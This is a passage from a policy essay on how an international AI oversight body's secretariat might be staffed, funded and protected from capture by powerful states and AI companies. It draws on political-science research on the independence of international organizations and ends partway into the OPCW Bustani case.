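# Designing the Secretariat of an International AI Oversight Body: Staff, Money, Location, Expertise and the Risk of Capture

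## What an international secretariat does and who might capture it

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organization. It prepares the organization's meetings, writes its reports, runs its programs and keeps its files. Governments usually create such an organization by treaty, and those that join are its member states. They meet in a governing body, a council or assembly where they vote and give the staff instructions. An executive head, usually titled director-general or secretary-general, leads the secretariat and answers to the governing body. During 2026 a growing number of governments asked for some kind of international body to oversee advanced AI. If they get one, its secretariat will do most of the body's work. The secretariat's independence from the member states and the AI companies will depend on who staffs it, who pays for it, where it is located and where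 it finds its technical experts.

In the United Nations, for example, all 193 member states vote in the General Assembly, while a Security Council of fifteen, five of them with a veto, handles peace and security. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, so any of the five can block a candidate. The staff have no say in the choice. A member state must nominate each candidate, and candidates must disclose their campaign financing, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. António Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and early that month the Council still had not agreed on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

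### How staff shape a decision they cannot vote on

In principle the members decide and the staff carry out their decisions, but in practice the division is less clear. A job that governments have already proposed for an AI oversight body shows why. In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, convene states when AI models cross a capability threshold. The President of the Republic of Finland published the appeal as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments agree to treat as dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Suppose the institution exists and a new model seems to be close to the threshold.

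Most governments cannot test a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), so they rely on the secretariat to notice problems and report them. The executive head judges whether the evidence justifies an emergency meeting or a paragraph in the annual report. That judgment often settles the matter, because a governing body seldom debates anything that is not on its agenda.

The secretariat's staff write the paper for the meeting. They choose whether to say that a model "has crossed" the threshold or "may be approaching" it, how much doubt to express, and which options to set out. Delegates can amend the paper, but many come from ministries with one official on the subject and a few days to read, and editing a draft is far easier than writing another.

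The secretariat's staff have the least influence when governments vote. A large state arrives with its own experts and its own interpretation of the test results, and it has spent the week lobbying other governments. The secretariat's control of information therefore gives it the most influence over the members that know least, and hardly any over a government with a good testing laboratory.

After the members vote, the staff take the lead again. If the members resolve that the developer must adopt "adequate" safeguards and that the secretariat should check, the staff decide what counts as adequate, whom to send and what to report back. Their report becomes an agenda item for the next meeting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works in much this way. Its inspectors report to a director general, who reports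 to a board of 35 governments. The board decides whether a country has broken its obligations, relying on the secretariat's account of what the inspectors found.

### Why governments cannot fully check the staff they appoint

Member states that delegate work to an international secretariat face what economists and political scientists call a principal-agent problem. The states are the principal and the secretariat is the agent. A principal hands a task to an agent who knows more or can do more, as a patient does with a surgeon. The agent may want something slightly different, and the principal cannot easily tell because it lacks the knowledge that made delegation worthwhile.

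Having many governments as a joint principal gives the agent extra room. Imagine three governments that must set the test score above which a model counts as dangerous. One wants 20, another 50 and the last 80, and each prefers a score closer to its own. The resolution they pass is vague, so the staff fill in the number and pick 70. If reversing the staff takes unanimity, 70 stands: the government that wants 80 will block anything lower, and the other two will block anything higher. The staff could have picked any number from 20 to 80 and kept it. If a simple majority can amend the number, the governments that want 20 and 50 will vote together for 50, and no other score can then win a majority against it. So a secretariat's freedom depends on how far apart its members are and how many of them it takes to overrule it, and a body that works by consensus gives a divided membership very little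 grip on its staff. (The example flatters the governments a little, since it assumes they know what a score of 70 means.)

Governments can control the secretariat more closely by demanding reports, sending auditors, restricting its budget or refusing its executive head a second term. The most useful check is a second opinion, but it is also the most expensive, and few governments will get one. A government that builds a laboratory good enough to check the secretariat's tests pays again for work it has delegated.

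A secretariat that tested AI models would know more than most of its member governments but less than the companies, which have the models, the training records and most of the people who understand them. Government control over the staff would not narrow the gap between the staff and the companies.

### Three ways an oversight body can go wrong

The oldest worry is that powerful states will control the secretariat. A large member can block a candidate for executive head, pay late, lend its own officials to the staff or refuse to cooperate. These tactics have more effect when the organization cannot do its job without that member, and such members are unusually hard to replace in AI. Guterres warned in November 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

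The second danger is control by the regulated industry. Economists have formal theories of why regulators come to favor the firms they regulate, but with AI, simpler facts explain much of the risk. The companies own what the staff need to examine, employ the people the staff would like to hire, and have more money than most of the governments involved. In Barbados, Guterres described power as moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons".

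Capture is the steady shift of an organization's decisions away from its stated purpose and toward the interests of a state or an industry. Even without outside influence, a staff answerable to nobody may widen its own mandate, protect its budget, or settle political questions as if they were technical. How much risk is acceptable and who should bear it are political questions, even when they are presented as test scores. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, write that scientists and engineers must supply the evidence but "cannot be asked to resolve distributional and political questions alone". Both took part in the UN advisory body on AI, which argued in 2023 that AI should not be left to a handful of companies or a few powerful states.

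They also rank the dangers, arguing that AI governance is mainly a problem between public authority and private power, and that people who cast China as the central obstacle have misread it. Much of this is right, since governments of every kind face a technology that private firms developed with little public oversight. But governments and companies sometimes want the same thing. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump brought together top AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). When a powerful government and its companies both want light rules, the companies don't need lobbyists at the international body, because a member state with a vote already supports their position.

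Protecting against one danger can increase another. Members who fear a runaway staff may insist on approving its reports line by line, which gives the most stubborn government control over the text. A staff with guaranteed income and long contracts can stand up to governments, but it can also ignore them. Staff hired from the labs understand the models, but they also have friends, and perhaps future jobs, at the companies they check.

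### What the body might do, and what each job invites

Chesterman and Hall want an agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not license every model. Other proposals move toward verification. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, a secretariat could employ inspectors as well as report writers.

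Assessing the science is the mildest of a secretariat's tasks, but it carries the greatest risk of an unaccountable staff. Nobody votes on how much weight each study gets, and few governments can tell a fair summary from a slanted one. The usual remedy is to have governments approve the text, which replaces that risk with pressure from states.

A secretariat that sets standards is likely to attract industry influence. Standards are long technical documents whose details can cost a company a great deal of money but get little public attention. Companies therefore send many well-prepared people to the meetings, and few others do. The staff may come to depend on the companies for drafts.

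Testing models gives the industry another way to influence the secretariat when developers control access. A tester who can only send a model ordinary queries learns less than one who can examine its internal parameters, so a developer that decides which kind of access to allow influences the result. An international staff would also have to keep up with models that change every few weeks, which would make it more dependent on developers' help.

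Powerful states matter most when the secretariat inspects data centers to check what computation is running inside. The largest sites are in a few countries, and some may do military work. The host government controls visas and access to the site, so it can delay a visit or limit it to certain halls. A rival government with good intelligence can steer inspectors toward the sites it wants exposed.

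Running an incident-reporting system, in which companies tell the body about serious failures and near misses, falls between these. The system depends on companies reporting against their own interest, so capture by industry is the main concern, though a government may also want to keep an attack on its own systems quiet.

All three dangers arise in the decision to convene states when a threshold is reached. The staff may call a meeting too readily, a government may press the executive head to wait, and the developer may dispute the measurement.

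### Why the question is live in late 2026

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Call for Control came out that week. On September 21, the Finnish president's office listed its signatories as leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, but they asked UN members only to "explore creating" a new institution.

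Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the General Assembly on September 26 for exploring all options, including a UN framework convention. Such a treaty sets broad principles and creates institutions but leaves the detail for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also said the world may need an institution to do for AI some of what the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union do in their fields. These models carry different dangers, since the telecommunication union mostly coordinates technical standards while the IAEA sends inspectors. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

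The calls for oversight had no deadline until November 23, when Guterres, at the close of a summit in Barbados, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the world trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. The deadline falls in the term of Guterres's successor, who has not yet been chosen.

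The most concrete text of the autumn is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public repository of non-sensitive findings, and work on incident reporting. Britain and Japan, absent in September, signed this one. The declaration creates no overseer. Safety standards remain a matter for "competent national authorities", and developers will support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which gives them considerable room to decline.

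As of early December 2026, no global body can order a company to hand over a model for testing or send inspectors into a data center against the wishes of its owner or host country. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is a forum for cooperation. The European Commission comes closest. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU and can evaluate the models itself. It can do so because 27 governments have given it the power to enforce a common law in a market that the companies want to sell to.

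## How independence is defined and measured, and whether it improves performance

Political scientists use the term formal independence for the independence set out in an international organization's treaty and rules, such as a guarantee that staff will take no instructions from any government. Actual independence is the freedom the secretariat has in practice to set its agenda and reach its own conclusions. Governments designing an AI oversight body can write formal independence into its treaty, but research on existing organizations suggests that actual independence depends surprisingly little on the treaty's text.

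### Turning a treaty into a score

For a long time scholars wrote about independent international organizations without measuring their independence. *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), by Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson, was an early attempt to measure it. The paper identified design features that give an institution some freedom from its member states, set rules for coding them, and applied those rules to regional trade blocs and similar arrangements. Its index covers how the members vote, what the permanent bureaucracy may do, and whether an independent body can settle disputes. A bloc with majority voting, a commission that can propose rules and a standing court scores high, while a bloc whose ministers meet once a year and must all agree scores low.

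A high score of this kind can come from strong staff or from governments that have given up their vetoes. In *Measuring International Authority*, Hooghe and Marks (2016) separate pooling, in which governments decide by joint vote, from delegation, in which they hand a decision to a body that doesn't take their orders. An AI body could have a great deal of pooling and still have a weak secretariat. Hooghe and Marks also acknowledge that coding can go wrong because documents are thin or contradict each other, or because two coders read the same rule differently.

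Michael Bauer and Jörn Ege built an index of the secretariat's own autonomy. In *Studying the autonomy of international secretariats across cases and over time*, they distinguish autonomy of will, the staff's ability to form their own preferences, from autonomy of action, their capacity to act on them. Suppose an AI body's analysts conclude that a model is dangerous, against the view of several large members, but cannot get the matter onto the agenda. They have autonomy of will without autonomy of action. A well-funded secretariat with strong legal powers that takes its opinions from the delegations has the reverse problem.

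Each of the eight indicators is scored from 0 to 1. *Konzeptualisierung und Vergleich der Autonomie internationaler Verwaltungen* (Bauer, Ege and Wagner, 2017) describes them with examples, and *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scoring levels and sums the scores to a total out of 8.

Four indicators concern will. The first two ask whether the staff can act as one body:

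- The share of staff who come from the ten largest nationalities, on the theory that people of similar background pull together. It was 35 percent at UNESCO and 84 percent at the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies.
- The share of staff with open-ended contracts. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had about 90 percent. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had none, and its staff must leave after ten years at most.
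- The share of the last five executive heads who had worked in the organization before they led it.
- The rank of the research department. A unit directly under the executive head scores 1, and a secretariat with no central research unit scores 0.

The other four concern action:

- Control of the agenda. The top score goes to a head who drafts it and whose items nobody can remove before the meeting.
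- Power to punish members that break the rules, from imposing sanctions (1) down to publishing critical reports (0).
- Staff per policy field, with 1,500 or more scoring 1 and fewer than 500 scoring 0. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had about 3,000 employees but spread them over seven fields, so it scores 0.
- The main source of money. An organization that earns its own income scores 1, one that lives on compulsory dues 0.5, and one that depends on voluntary gifts 0.

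Bauer, Ege and Wagner scored twenty secretariats, each with more than 250 employees, on their ability to form their own will and to act on it, using treaties, budgets, staff rules and minutes collected between 2012 and 2014. On will, most had either a cohesive staff or a staff well equipped to form its own views, but seldom both. The secretariats differed more in their ability to act. The World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the European Commission combined strong powers with ample resources, while the secretariats of the OSCE, the IMO, the World Meteorological Organization and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN had little of either. Only four secretariats scored high on both will and action, and they worked mainly in economic regulation.

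The scores measure a secretariat's potential, not what it does with it. The World Health Organization (WHO) was the best equipped in the sample to form its own views but had very low cohesion. The researchers suggest this may help explain its slow and badly coordinated response to Ebola in 2014, though they call the idea a hypothesis, and one epidemic isn't enough evidence to settle it. The World Bank's staff used their freedom to shape the global agenda on poverty, but they also tended to force complicated problems into patterns they already knew.

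The nationality indicator looks wrong for an AI body, because a secretariat that recruited most of its engineers from the United States and China would score well on it even though few other governments would consider the secretariat independent.

### An imagined AI body on the index

Suppose governments create an AI oversight body with one field of work. The table scores it three times: as its founders planned it, as a researcher would score it fifteen years later from the treaty, budget and staff statistics, and as it works by then. (It leaves out a detail of the contracts indicator, which also takes account of whether staff must rotate between posts.)

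| Indicator | Founders' plan | Fifteen years later | Plan | Documents | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest nationalities | Half the staff | Half the staff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open-ended contracts | 80% of staff | 20% of staff | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Heads promoted from within | Three in five | None, all former ministers | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Research unit | Directly under the head | Directly under the head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
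| Agenda | Head drafts it, nobody can remove items | Large members clear the draft in private | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | Head may call for them | Head never does, and only publishes reports | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Staff in the field | 1,000 | 300 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Main source of money | Compulsory dues | Voluntary gifts | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 8** | | | **5.7** | **3.4** | **1.7** |

Anyone who reads the accounts can see the fall from 5.7 to 3.4. A researcher would have to ask the staff to find the further fall to 1.7, because the treaty still gives the head the right to set the agenda and call for sanctions. The research unit keeps its perfect score even if AI developers decide which models it may test and how closely.

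### Paper and practice in 53 organizations

For *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall surveyed the heads of 53 organizations, most of them intergovernmental, and all 53 responded. The survey asked whether the permanent staff propose new policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda, and how the governing body usually makes decisions. Majority voting scored 1, a supermajority 0.5 and unanimity 0. Lall used financial statements to add the share of contributions that came from sources other than states and the share of income that the organization earned itself. These six numbers make up the score for actual independence. The score for formal independence covers the same six items but is based on the organization's charter and rules.

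The two scores had a correlation of 0.35, on a scale where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. Formal rules therefore accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in actual independence. In almost four-fifths of the organizations the two scores differed after rounding, and in around 40 percent of those cases they differed by at least two points out of six. (Lall reports that the correlation is not statistically significant, which is odd, since 0.35 across 53 organizations would pass the usual test. Either way the link is weak.)

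Lall argues that governments found an organization for the common benefit it will bring, but when a later decision threatens an export industry or an ally, they would rather interfere with the organization than accept the loss. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem. At home, a government can guard against it by setting up an independent central bank, whose statute the courts will enforce. No court does that reliably for an international secretariat. Governments also cannot foresee which decisions will hurt them, and they find formal rules hard to amend, so they work around the rules.

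This reverses the usual worry that staff will stray from their organization's purpose. Lall argues that governments are the ones with a reason to stray, whereas officials who want bigger budgets do best when their organization visibly succeeds, and many joined because they believed in its purpose.

### Whether independence improves performance

Lall measured performance using reviews that five donor governments (Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) published between 2011 and 2013, when they were deciding which organizations to fund. The British and Australian reviews scored each organization on six points, including results, cost control, and transparency. The ratings broadly agreed with one another (an average correlation of 0.49) and with surveys that included developing countries (0.44), which suggests that governments were not just favoring organizations that served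 their interests.

Organizations with more actual independence performed better. The relationship was statistically significant at the 1 percent level in five of six analyses, after Lall controlled for each organization's size and age and whether it had offices abroad. Formal independence had no significant relationship with performance in any of the six.

Good performance might lead to independence, rather than the reverse, because governments leave well-run organizations alone. Lall tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, which must influence performance only through its effect on independence. Lall chose the technical complexity of the organization's work, and the results held. But one of the two measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with an advanced degree in the organization's field, and well-qualified managers could plausibly improve performance directly.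 Lall warns that nobody can verify that complexity affects performance only through independence, and suggests that technical organizations may find it easier to demonstrate progress.

The comparison of two food agencies in Rome is more convincing, partly because it shows that independence and performance affect each other. The FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP) have similar missions, memberships and staff numbers, and governments gave both secretariats wide powers on paper. Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general proposes action, drafts the budget and sets the agenda, and members decide by majority. In practice, committees of government delegates write the main proposals, and members decide nearly everything by consensus. Food-exporting countries used their influence to block a world food reserve, which they feared would lower prices. The FAO's poor results then made governments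 less willing to trust its secretariat.

At the WFP, the staff write the plans and the budget, and the board mostly approves them. During the Cold War, the staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam although the United States, the WFP's largest donor, opposed them. In most of these cases, the United States let the project pass because it expected to lose a vote. Administration accounted for about 7 percent of the WFP's spending over its history, against around a fifth at the FAO. Some of the gap probably reflects the difference between delivering food and advising on farm policy, and the number of people fed is much easier to count than the effect of advice.

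### Where actual independence comes from

If the rules matter so little, something else must protect a secretariat. Lall finds two sources, and both predicted actual independence across the sample.

Technical work protects the staff's independence because governments cannot easily write alternative proposals or see whom a policy will hurt. In 2011, more than half of the senior managers at the World Food Programme had a graduate degree in engineering or business administration. At the Food and Agriculture Organization, the director-general was the only senior manager with a graduate degree in agricultural science or public health.

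Outside allies also help if they share the organization's aims, do real work with it and have resources of their own. The WFP's allies include about 1,250 non-governmental organizations, which lobby at home when a government interferes. A WFP official credited charities such as CARE and Save the Children with persuading the United States to drop its opposition to buying food near the people who need it. Most of the FAO's partnerships, by contrast, were symbolic.

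Lall gives unanimity the lowest score because it lets any government block what the staff propose, but unanimity can also protect the staff. In the earlier example, in which three governments set a test score for dangerous models, no government could get the votes to overrule the staff. A veto protects the staff when they may act until the members stop them, rather than needing permission first. An AI treaty could therefore let an inspection go ahead unless the governing body votes against it, which may protect the staff's independence more than a page of language about impartiality would.

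Other research is more positive about formal rules. Bauer and colleagues cite two studies of national regulators that disagree. Hanretty and Koop found that legal independence was an important determinant of independence in practice, while Maggetti found the two largely unconnected. National regulators have courts behind them, which may explain some of the difference from international bodies. Bauer and colleagues also argue that habits matter. Some staffs wait for instructions while others look for problems and allies, and a strong legal position does not reliably lead staff to take the initiative.

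### When staff sway a decision

Independence matters little unless secretariats affect what governments decide. In 2016 Eckhard and Ege reviewed 83 books and articles from fifty years of research and found general agreement that international staff influence policy. The extent of staff influence depends on the decision's scope and political prominence. Beyond that, scholars still disagreed about which conditions matter and even about how officials behave.

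*Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter* (Ege, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) examines when staff influence decisions, using 69 interviews about 17 decisions at the FAO, the WHO, UNESCO and the International Labour Organization (ILO). It counts staff as influential only if they wanted a particular outcome, worked for it and got at least part of it. Staff were influential in 11 of the 17 decisions.

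When a decision was both technically complex and contested among the members, even a weak secretariat could shape it. After the Rana Plaza garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh, the ILO's staff wrote the report that framed the debate on global supply chains. In 2016, governments, employers and unions adopted a resolution asking the ILO to review its standards, as the staff had wanted. When a decision was only complex or only contested, secretariats with autonomy of will had influence, while powers and resources alone made no visible difference. The WHO's staff had both powers and resources, but they only facilitated an uncontested 2019 resolution about community health workers.

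There is little evidence for the finding about will, because only one of the four organizations, the FAO, scored high on it, so the finding may be specific to the FAO. None of the four scored high on both will and action.

It also fits poorly with Lall's account, in which delegates dominate the FAO. The two studies measure different things, since Lall scored the whole organization's freedom, while Ege and colleagues followed the FAO's staff through five decisions, most of them on non-binding texts such as guidelines on soil management. A secretariat can have considerable influence over guidelines while governments tightly control the budget.

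Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold would be complex and almost certainly contested, so on this evidence even a weak secretariat would have some influence. But Ege and colleagues also found that staff had less influence when a decision had binding or immediate consequences for governments. An AI secretariat would therefore probably have more say over how to run a test than over what happens to a company that fails it.

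### Independent of whom?

All these measures concern independence from states. The 53 organizations Lall studied mostly work in areas such as development, health, education and humanitarian aid. Bauer, Ege and Wagner scored twenty secretariats, and few besides the European Commission can act directly against a company. None of this research shows how an independent secretariat performs when a private firm has the most to lose from its findings.

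Measures of independence can be badly misleading about funding. In Lall's index, income from private donors raises an organization's independence because governments cannot cut it off. The WHO got more than half its contributions from non-state sources in 2009–11, the largest share in the sample. Bauer, Ege and Wagner give the WHO's finances a score of 0 because it depended on voluntary gifts that donors tied to particular purposes. If three AI developers paid most of an oversight body's bills through such gifts, the body would score as more independent on Lall's index. Bauer, Ege and Wagner's measure would give its finances a 0, as it would if the gifts came from Norway.

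Lall's sources of protection have the same flaw. The allies that protect a secretariat can include businesses, and an AI developer could help the body resist an interfering government. But the body should be especially wary of owing favors to AI developers. Technical complexity protects a secretariat that knows more than its members. An AI secretariat would know less than the companies, so complexity could make it dependent on them.

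Rixen and Linder, in *The Independence of International Institutions*, come closer to the problem. They scored 25 global financial regulators from 1963 to 2017 and recorded whether public officials or private actors sit on them. But they too define independence as freedom from national governments, so a panel of bankers could count as independent. That is a serious gap, because *The Political Economy of International Organizations*, a broad review of the research, finds that the behavior of international organizations often reflects the preferences of interest groups as well as those of politicians and bureaucrats.

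An index for an AI body would need a second score, for independence from AI companies. It could count the share of technical staff who recently worked for a developer or expect to return to one, the share of income from the industry, and the share of tests that a developer could have refused. Researchers could collect the first two from staff and budget records, much as Bauer and Ege did for states. The third would require a survey like Lall's, because written records would not distinguish access that a company may withdraw at any time from access it has to give.

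## Choosing the head and the staff

Governments can influence a secretariat through its staffing, without changing its treaty. They can block a candidate for executive head, refuse the head a second term, lobby for a compatriot's promotion, or lend the secretariat an official whose salary they continue to pay. Most of these methods are legal, and all are harder to detect than instructions to staff.

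### What the UN Charter requires

Article 100 of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the United Nations, forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government "or from any other authority external to the Organization". Member states promise not to try to influence them. The phrase about other authorities covers companies, so an AI body that copied the article would also forbid its staff to take orders from a developer. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff. Competence and integrity come first, with "due regard" to hiring from as many parts of the world as possible.

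About a century ago, the League of Nations became the first intergovernmental body that expected its staff to be loyal to it alone. Earlier international bureaus had borrowed national officials. No treaty obliged the League's members to respect this loyalty, but its first Secretary-General, the British civil servant Eric Drummond, ran the staff on British lines, neutral and anonymous, and this worked well for about ten years. The UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed American employees suspected of communist sympathies. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, calls this a fundamental mistake that made it easier for other governments to interfere. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that governments founding an AI body should choose its first head more carefully than any later one.

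Almost everyone now accepts the principle that staff should be independent. Tavadian reviewed the staff rules and codes of conduct of 35 organizations and found this principle in all of them, though each applied it differently. International organizations often have broad formal hiring powers too. According to *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, the WHO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and UNESCO have always had the right to recruit staff without their members' explicit approval. But governments that have no vote on appointments lobby to influence them.

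### Quotas and reserved posts

UN officials apply "due regard" for geography by calculating a desirable range of professional posts for each member state. Dues determine 55 percent of the posts, membership itself 40 percent and population 5 percent. With 3,000 posts to share among 193 members, a country that pays 20 percent of the dues and has 4 percent of the world's people would have a target of about 342 posts. A country that pays 1 percent of the dues and has 18 percent of the world's people would have a target of about 50.

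The range is a target that the UN often misses. From 2015 to 2022, Americans were mostly below target at five organizations, including the WHO and the IAEA, according to Government Executive's *New analysis shows U.S. staff are underrepresented at the UN* (2024). The audit behind that finding, GAO's *State Department Should Better Assess Its Efforts to Increase Employment of Americans*, warns that global competitors increasingly place their citizens at UN agencies to expand their influence. (GAO is the audit office of the US Congress.)

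The most influential posts fall outside the formula because governments bargain over them one at a time. The General Assembly resolved that "as a general rule" no national of a state should succeed a compatriot in a senior post, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. But French nationals have long headed peacekeeping, Americans political affairs, Britons humanitarian affairs and Russians counter-terrorism, according to IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). Chinese nationals have headed economic and social affairs since 2007. The current head, Li Junhua, was previously China's ambassador to Italy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026). The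 Security Council's five permanent members make up under 3 percent of the UN's membership, but their nationals received more than 20 percent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022, by the Center on International Cooperation's count.

The UN's yearbooks list the holders of about 80 of its most senior posts each year. In the lists for 1947 to 2007, the five countries most overrepresented relative to their population were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Since 1950 Sweden has had about 0.1 percent of the world's people and 4.3 percent of the posts, while China averaged about 1 percent of the posts. The United States held over 30 percent in the early years, but its share fell until around 1980, with most of the loss going to its allies. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41 percent in 1965 and 45 percent in 2005, although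 their share of world population fell from 18 to 13 percent.

Money and diplomacy predict these shares better than population does. Across countries, population accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in senior posts and dues for about 70 percent, though dues track national income too closely to separate the effect of paying from the effect of being rich. The most reliable predictor over time was diplomatic effort. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. An embassy count is only a proxy for effort, though, and a government that opens embassies is probably lobbying in other ways too. Countries with little corruption also did well, which would fit the Charter's integrity requirement, but that pattern disappeared after controls for wealth.

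Countries gain professional staff at an international agency when one of their nationals gets a top job there. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country with a national as head or deputy head saw its professional staff there grow about 4 percent a year faster than it otherwise would have. At that rate, a country with 100 professionals would have roughly 20 more after a five-year term than it would have had without the appointment. Clerical staff, whom agencies hire locally, showed no such effect. The growth began only after the appointment, which makes it more likely that the appointment caused it. This happens partly because heads attract voluntary contributions from their home countries, and donors often get a say in who runs the programs they fund.

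None of this shows that officials obey their governments, and the direct evidence for that is mostly anecdotal, some of it from rival states. A US Senate committee claimed in 1985 that the 800 Soviet nationals at the UN reported to Soviet missions and that about a quarter were intelligence officers. The official inquiry into the UN's Oil-for-Food program in Iraq found in 2005 that private parties commonly contacted UN staff from their own country for help, which would be a concern for an AI body whose engineers had compatriots at the labs. Competence is a separate problem. Among more than 1,600 senior UN appointments between 1950 and 2022, populist governments were more likely to put forward underqualified people, but only when they led powerful states.

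The case for quotas is that governments are more likely to trust a secretariat that employs people from countries like their own. The United Nations reported that the share of senior staff from developing countries rose in the five years to 2022, but Parízek and Stephen argue in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations* that rising powers still have a long way to go and are looking for other routes. China already has one in AI, its own cooperation organization. But copying the UN's formula would make the problem worse, because it would reserve most posts for the largest payers, which include the two countries with the most powerful AI companies. A cap on any one nationality would serve an AI body better, especially if it also applied to the testing department. The United States and China might still each demand a reserved deputy's post as a condition of joining. The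 founders would probably have to agree, but they could refuse to give either country the post responsible for signing the test results.

### When staff act without permission

In early 2003 SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, spread from southern China to other countries. The WHO's rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and its staff had never directly warned travelers away from a country. They now issued such warnings, over the objections of some of the governments concerned. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the seven judges of the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, began accepting written arguments from environmental groups and other private parties, although many WTO members thought the judges had no right to do so.

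In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson identify two conditions for staff to act independently of member governments. First, the staff must have views of their own. Doctors share training and a sense of what an outbreak demands, while officials on loan from many ministries are less likely to have a common outlook. Second, the staff must have room to act, which they have when they need no prior approval and members find it hard to unite against them. The WHO's expert reports need only the director-general's approval, and no majority of governments can alter them. WTO members decide by consensus, so they could not agree to reverse the judges.

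In *Dutiful agents, rogue actors, or both?*, Cortell and Peterson (2006) chose these two cases to illustrate an argument, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the staff's discretion from that of voting rules. Such cases are also rare, and Cortell and Peterson emphasize that the staff of both organizations usually did what the members intended.

A wider comparison supports this. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, used reports by the UN's inspection unit to study sixteen UN organizations. Agency slack means that staff act in ways the organization's members did not want. The researchers scored each organization on four features and found two combinations that consistently went with slack. Both included staffing rules that favored the secretariat, such as competitive recruitment and few donor-funded posts.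 One combined these rules with wide access for outside groups, and the other with a vague mandate and power spread across departments. The two combinations covered nine of the eleven cases of slack.

Heldt and colleagues measured slack indirectly, by checking whether governments had hired evaluators, created a monitoring committee, or cut the budget or staff, so they may have picked up governments' displeasure as much as the staff's behavior. For an AI body, some displeasure would be a good sign. In the study, the FAO's secretariat controlled its own hiring but showed little slack, which Heldt and colleagues attribute partly to short contracts and high turnover. At the Universal Postal Union, the director-general had so much control over hiring that he promoted people who were not qualified for their posts. A secretariat that hires without interference from governments still needs rules requiring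 it to hire on merit.

### Removing a head: José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects the destruction of chemical weapons and the industry that could make them. The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became its first director-general in 1997. In 2000 the members reappointed him, a year early and without opposition, for a second term running until May 2005.

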